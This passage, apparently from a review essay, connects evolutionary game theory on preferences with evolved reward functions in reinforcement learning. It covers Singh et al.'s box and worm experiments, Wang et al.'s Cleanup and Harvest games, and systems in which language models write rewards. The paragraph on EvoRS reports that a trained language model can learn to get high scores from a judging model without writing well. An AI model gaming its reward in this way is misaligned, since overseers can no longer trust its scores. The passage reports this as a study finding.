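A slower side can also lose, depending on whether both sides are at first becoming more or less aggressive. Suppose two populations play the Hawk-Dove game only against each other, each following the best-response dynamic, and one adjusts half as fast as the other. If both start with 60% Hawks, both at first shift toward Dove. The faster population falls below 50% Hawks first, which makes Hawk the best response for the slower one. The slower population ends up all Hawks and earns 2, while the faster one earns nothing.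 If both start with 40% Hawks, they at first shift toward Hawk, the faster population passes 50% first, and the outcome is reversed.

Earlier simulations by Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki let noise and strategies evolve at the same rate and produced no such split. But their players occupied a grid and had only a few possible noise levels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed.

### Rewards that compensate for limited learning

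Researchers who train artificial agents can make the same distinction between fitness and what a learner aims at. In Singh, Lewis and colleagues' *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), an agent learns from an internal reward function that stays fixed for life, and a separate fitness function measures how well the agent did. The best reward function gives the highest expected fitness across a range of environments, once the agent has learned from it. The previous sections compared learned Q-functions to preferences, but here the inherited taste is the reward function, from which the agent learns a Q-function.

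Their first experiment used a small grid with two boxes in randomly chosen corners. Food was available only if the agent opened a closed box and ate at the next step. Fitness was the amount eaten in a lifetime. In one version the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes contained no food during the first 10,000.

Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions. The best ones rewarded opening a box more than most other states in which the agent was hungry, even though opening a box adds nothing to fitness. Agents with these reward functions practised with the boxes before food appeared and were ready to eat when it did. They collected more food than agents with the best reward function that depended only on eating.

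In the models of strategic preferences described earlier, a preference that differs from fitness can benefit its holder because other players respond to it. This agent is alone, and its reward differs from fitness because learning takes time. Singh and colleagues explain that a simple reward for eating would be enough if the agent lived long enough in a stable environment and used a learning method sure to converge. Assuming that learning has finished would therefore remove the reason for the evolved taste in this experiment.

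More time would not have solved the problem in their second experiment. A worm appears at the end of one of three corridors, and after the agent eats it, a new one appears in another corridor. The agent cannot see the worm from a distance, and its model of the world does not record where it has already looked. With a reward only for eating, the agent usually got stuck and ate about 1 worm in 10,000 steps, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to doing something the agent had not done recently. With it, the agent ate 409 worms.

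Evolved rewards can therefore compensate for either a short life or a poor method of learning. The experiments do not isolate how the value of these rewards changes with lifespan, because the two versions of the box experiment differ both in lifespan and in when food appears. Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards directly, so their results do not show what path an evolving population would take.

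### Evolving a concern for other players

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) evolved rewards in a population of 50 agents. Groups of five played one of two apple-collecting games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only where other apples remain nearby, so an agent that picks quickly reduces everyone's future harvest.

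Each agent learned from its own apples and penalties plus an internal reward, which a small neural network calculated from all five agents' recent earnings. Agents changed their policies quickly by reinforcement learning. The weights of the reward networks changed slowly through selection and mutation. The experiment compared several arrangements:

| Reward network | Choice of group | Result |
|---|---|---|
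| None | Random | No reward in Cleanup, about 400 in Harvest |
| One per agent | Random | No better in Cleanup, somewhat better in Harvest |
| None | Cooperators grouped together | Same as with no network and random groups |
| One per agent | Cooperators grouped together | High |
| One shared by the group | Random | High |

With separate networks and random groups, selection favoured selfish rewards, as the theory of hidden preferences predicts. Grouping cooperators together helped, much as assortative matching helps *Homo moralis*, but only if the agents could also evolve an internal reward.

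The shared reward network succeeded without special grouping because it was selected by a different measure of fitness. Wang and colleagues selected policies by each agent's own earnings, but selected shared reward networks by the whole group's earnings. The result therefore shows that selection for group success can produce a reward from which selfishly selected policies learn to cooperate, but it does not explain how selection among individuals would bring about such an arrangement.

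A network had to be in use for 4 million agent steps, or about 4,000 episodes, before selection could act on it, which made the measure of its fitness more accurate. Fast and slow change were less cleanly separated than in the economic models, because selection also copied successful policies. The policies, which were the fast quantity, therefore changed through both learning and inheritance.

In a variant of the experiment, the internal reward depended on how much each agent expected to earn instead of what it had recently earned. Performance was generally worse and less stable. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward networks in this variant could not be useful until the agents had learned good value estimates. A slow preference that depends on a learned estimate may need even more time between rounds of selection.

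### Language models that write rewards

Recent systems use language models to write reward functions as code. In *R^2E* (2026), a language model combines the two best reward functions after each evaluation cycle and makes small changes to the result. *Habitats* (Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama, 2026) maintains a population of rewards, each paired with a policy trained on it. One language model chooses what kinds of behaviour to explore next, and another writes the rewards.

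This system has no outside measure of fitness. A reward survives only if the policy trained on it scores at least as well on it as every other policy in the population, and better than random behaviour. If every policy had learned perfectly, all rewards that allow improvement over random behaviour would survive. But each policy gets limited training, so one trained on a different reward may score better. Much of the selection pressure therefore comes from unfinished learning, and it favours rewards that agents can learn quickly.

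Bolouri and colleagues tested the method in a card environment and three simulated movement tasks, with three runs of each. It produced more varied behaviour than two simpler methods, including backward galloping by a simulated cheetah. They also trained a controller to choose among 15 of the evolved card policies for new tasks. After 10,000 episodes, it beat policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes in 62% of comparisons. These figures don't count the computation used to evolve the card policies.

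Waiting for behaviour to settle can also be harmful. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) train language models to write and to play characters, with another language model scoring the answers. As training continues, the model can learn to get high scores without writing well, or its answers can all start to receive similar scores. Either way, the reward stops being a useful guide. A designer program therefore reviews the scoring system every five training steps, tests possible changes on recent answers, and keeps the current system if no change improves it.

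This method gave the best results according to all three judges, with gains of 2.1 points in writing and 4.8 in role-play. Li and colleagues also report that a comprehensive but fixed scoring system did not remain reliable. The reward here changes because a designer finds faults in it. This has no equivalent in the models of preference evolution, where fitness is correct by definition, so more time to adapt never lets players exploit errors in it. When the reward is imperfect, a larger gap between the speeds gives the policy more time to learn the wrong behaviour.

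A direct test of the separation would vary how much agents learn between rounds of selection and keep everything else fixed. McAvoy and colleagues did this for learning rules in small games, and Roca and colleagues similarly varied the number of games played between births. Wang and colleagues used only one waiting period. Bolouri and colleagues extended the card experiment from 15 to 30 generations and found that their main comparison did not change. The extension gave selection more time, but each new policy still received the same amount of training.
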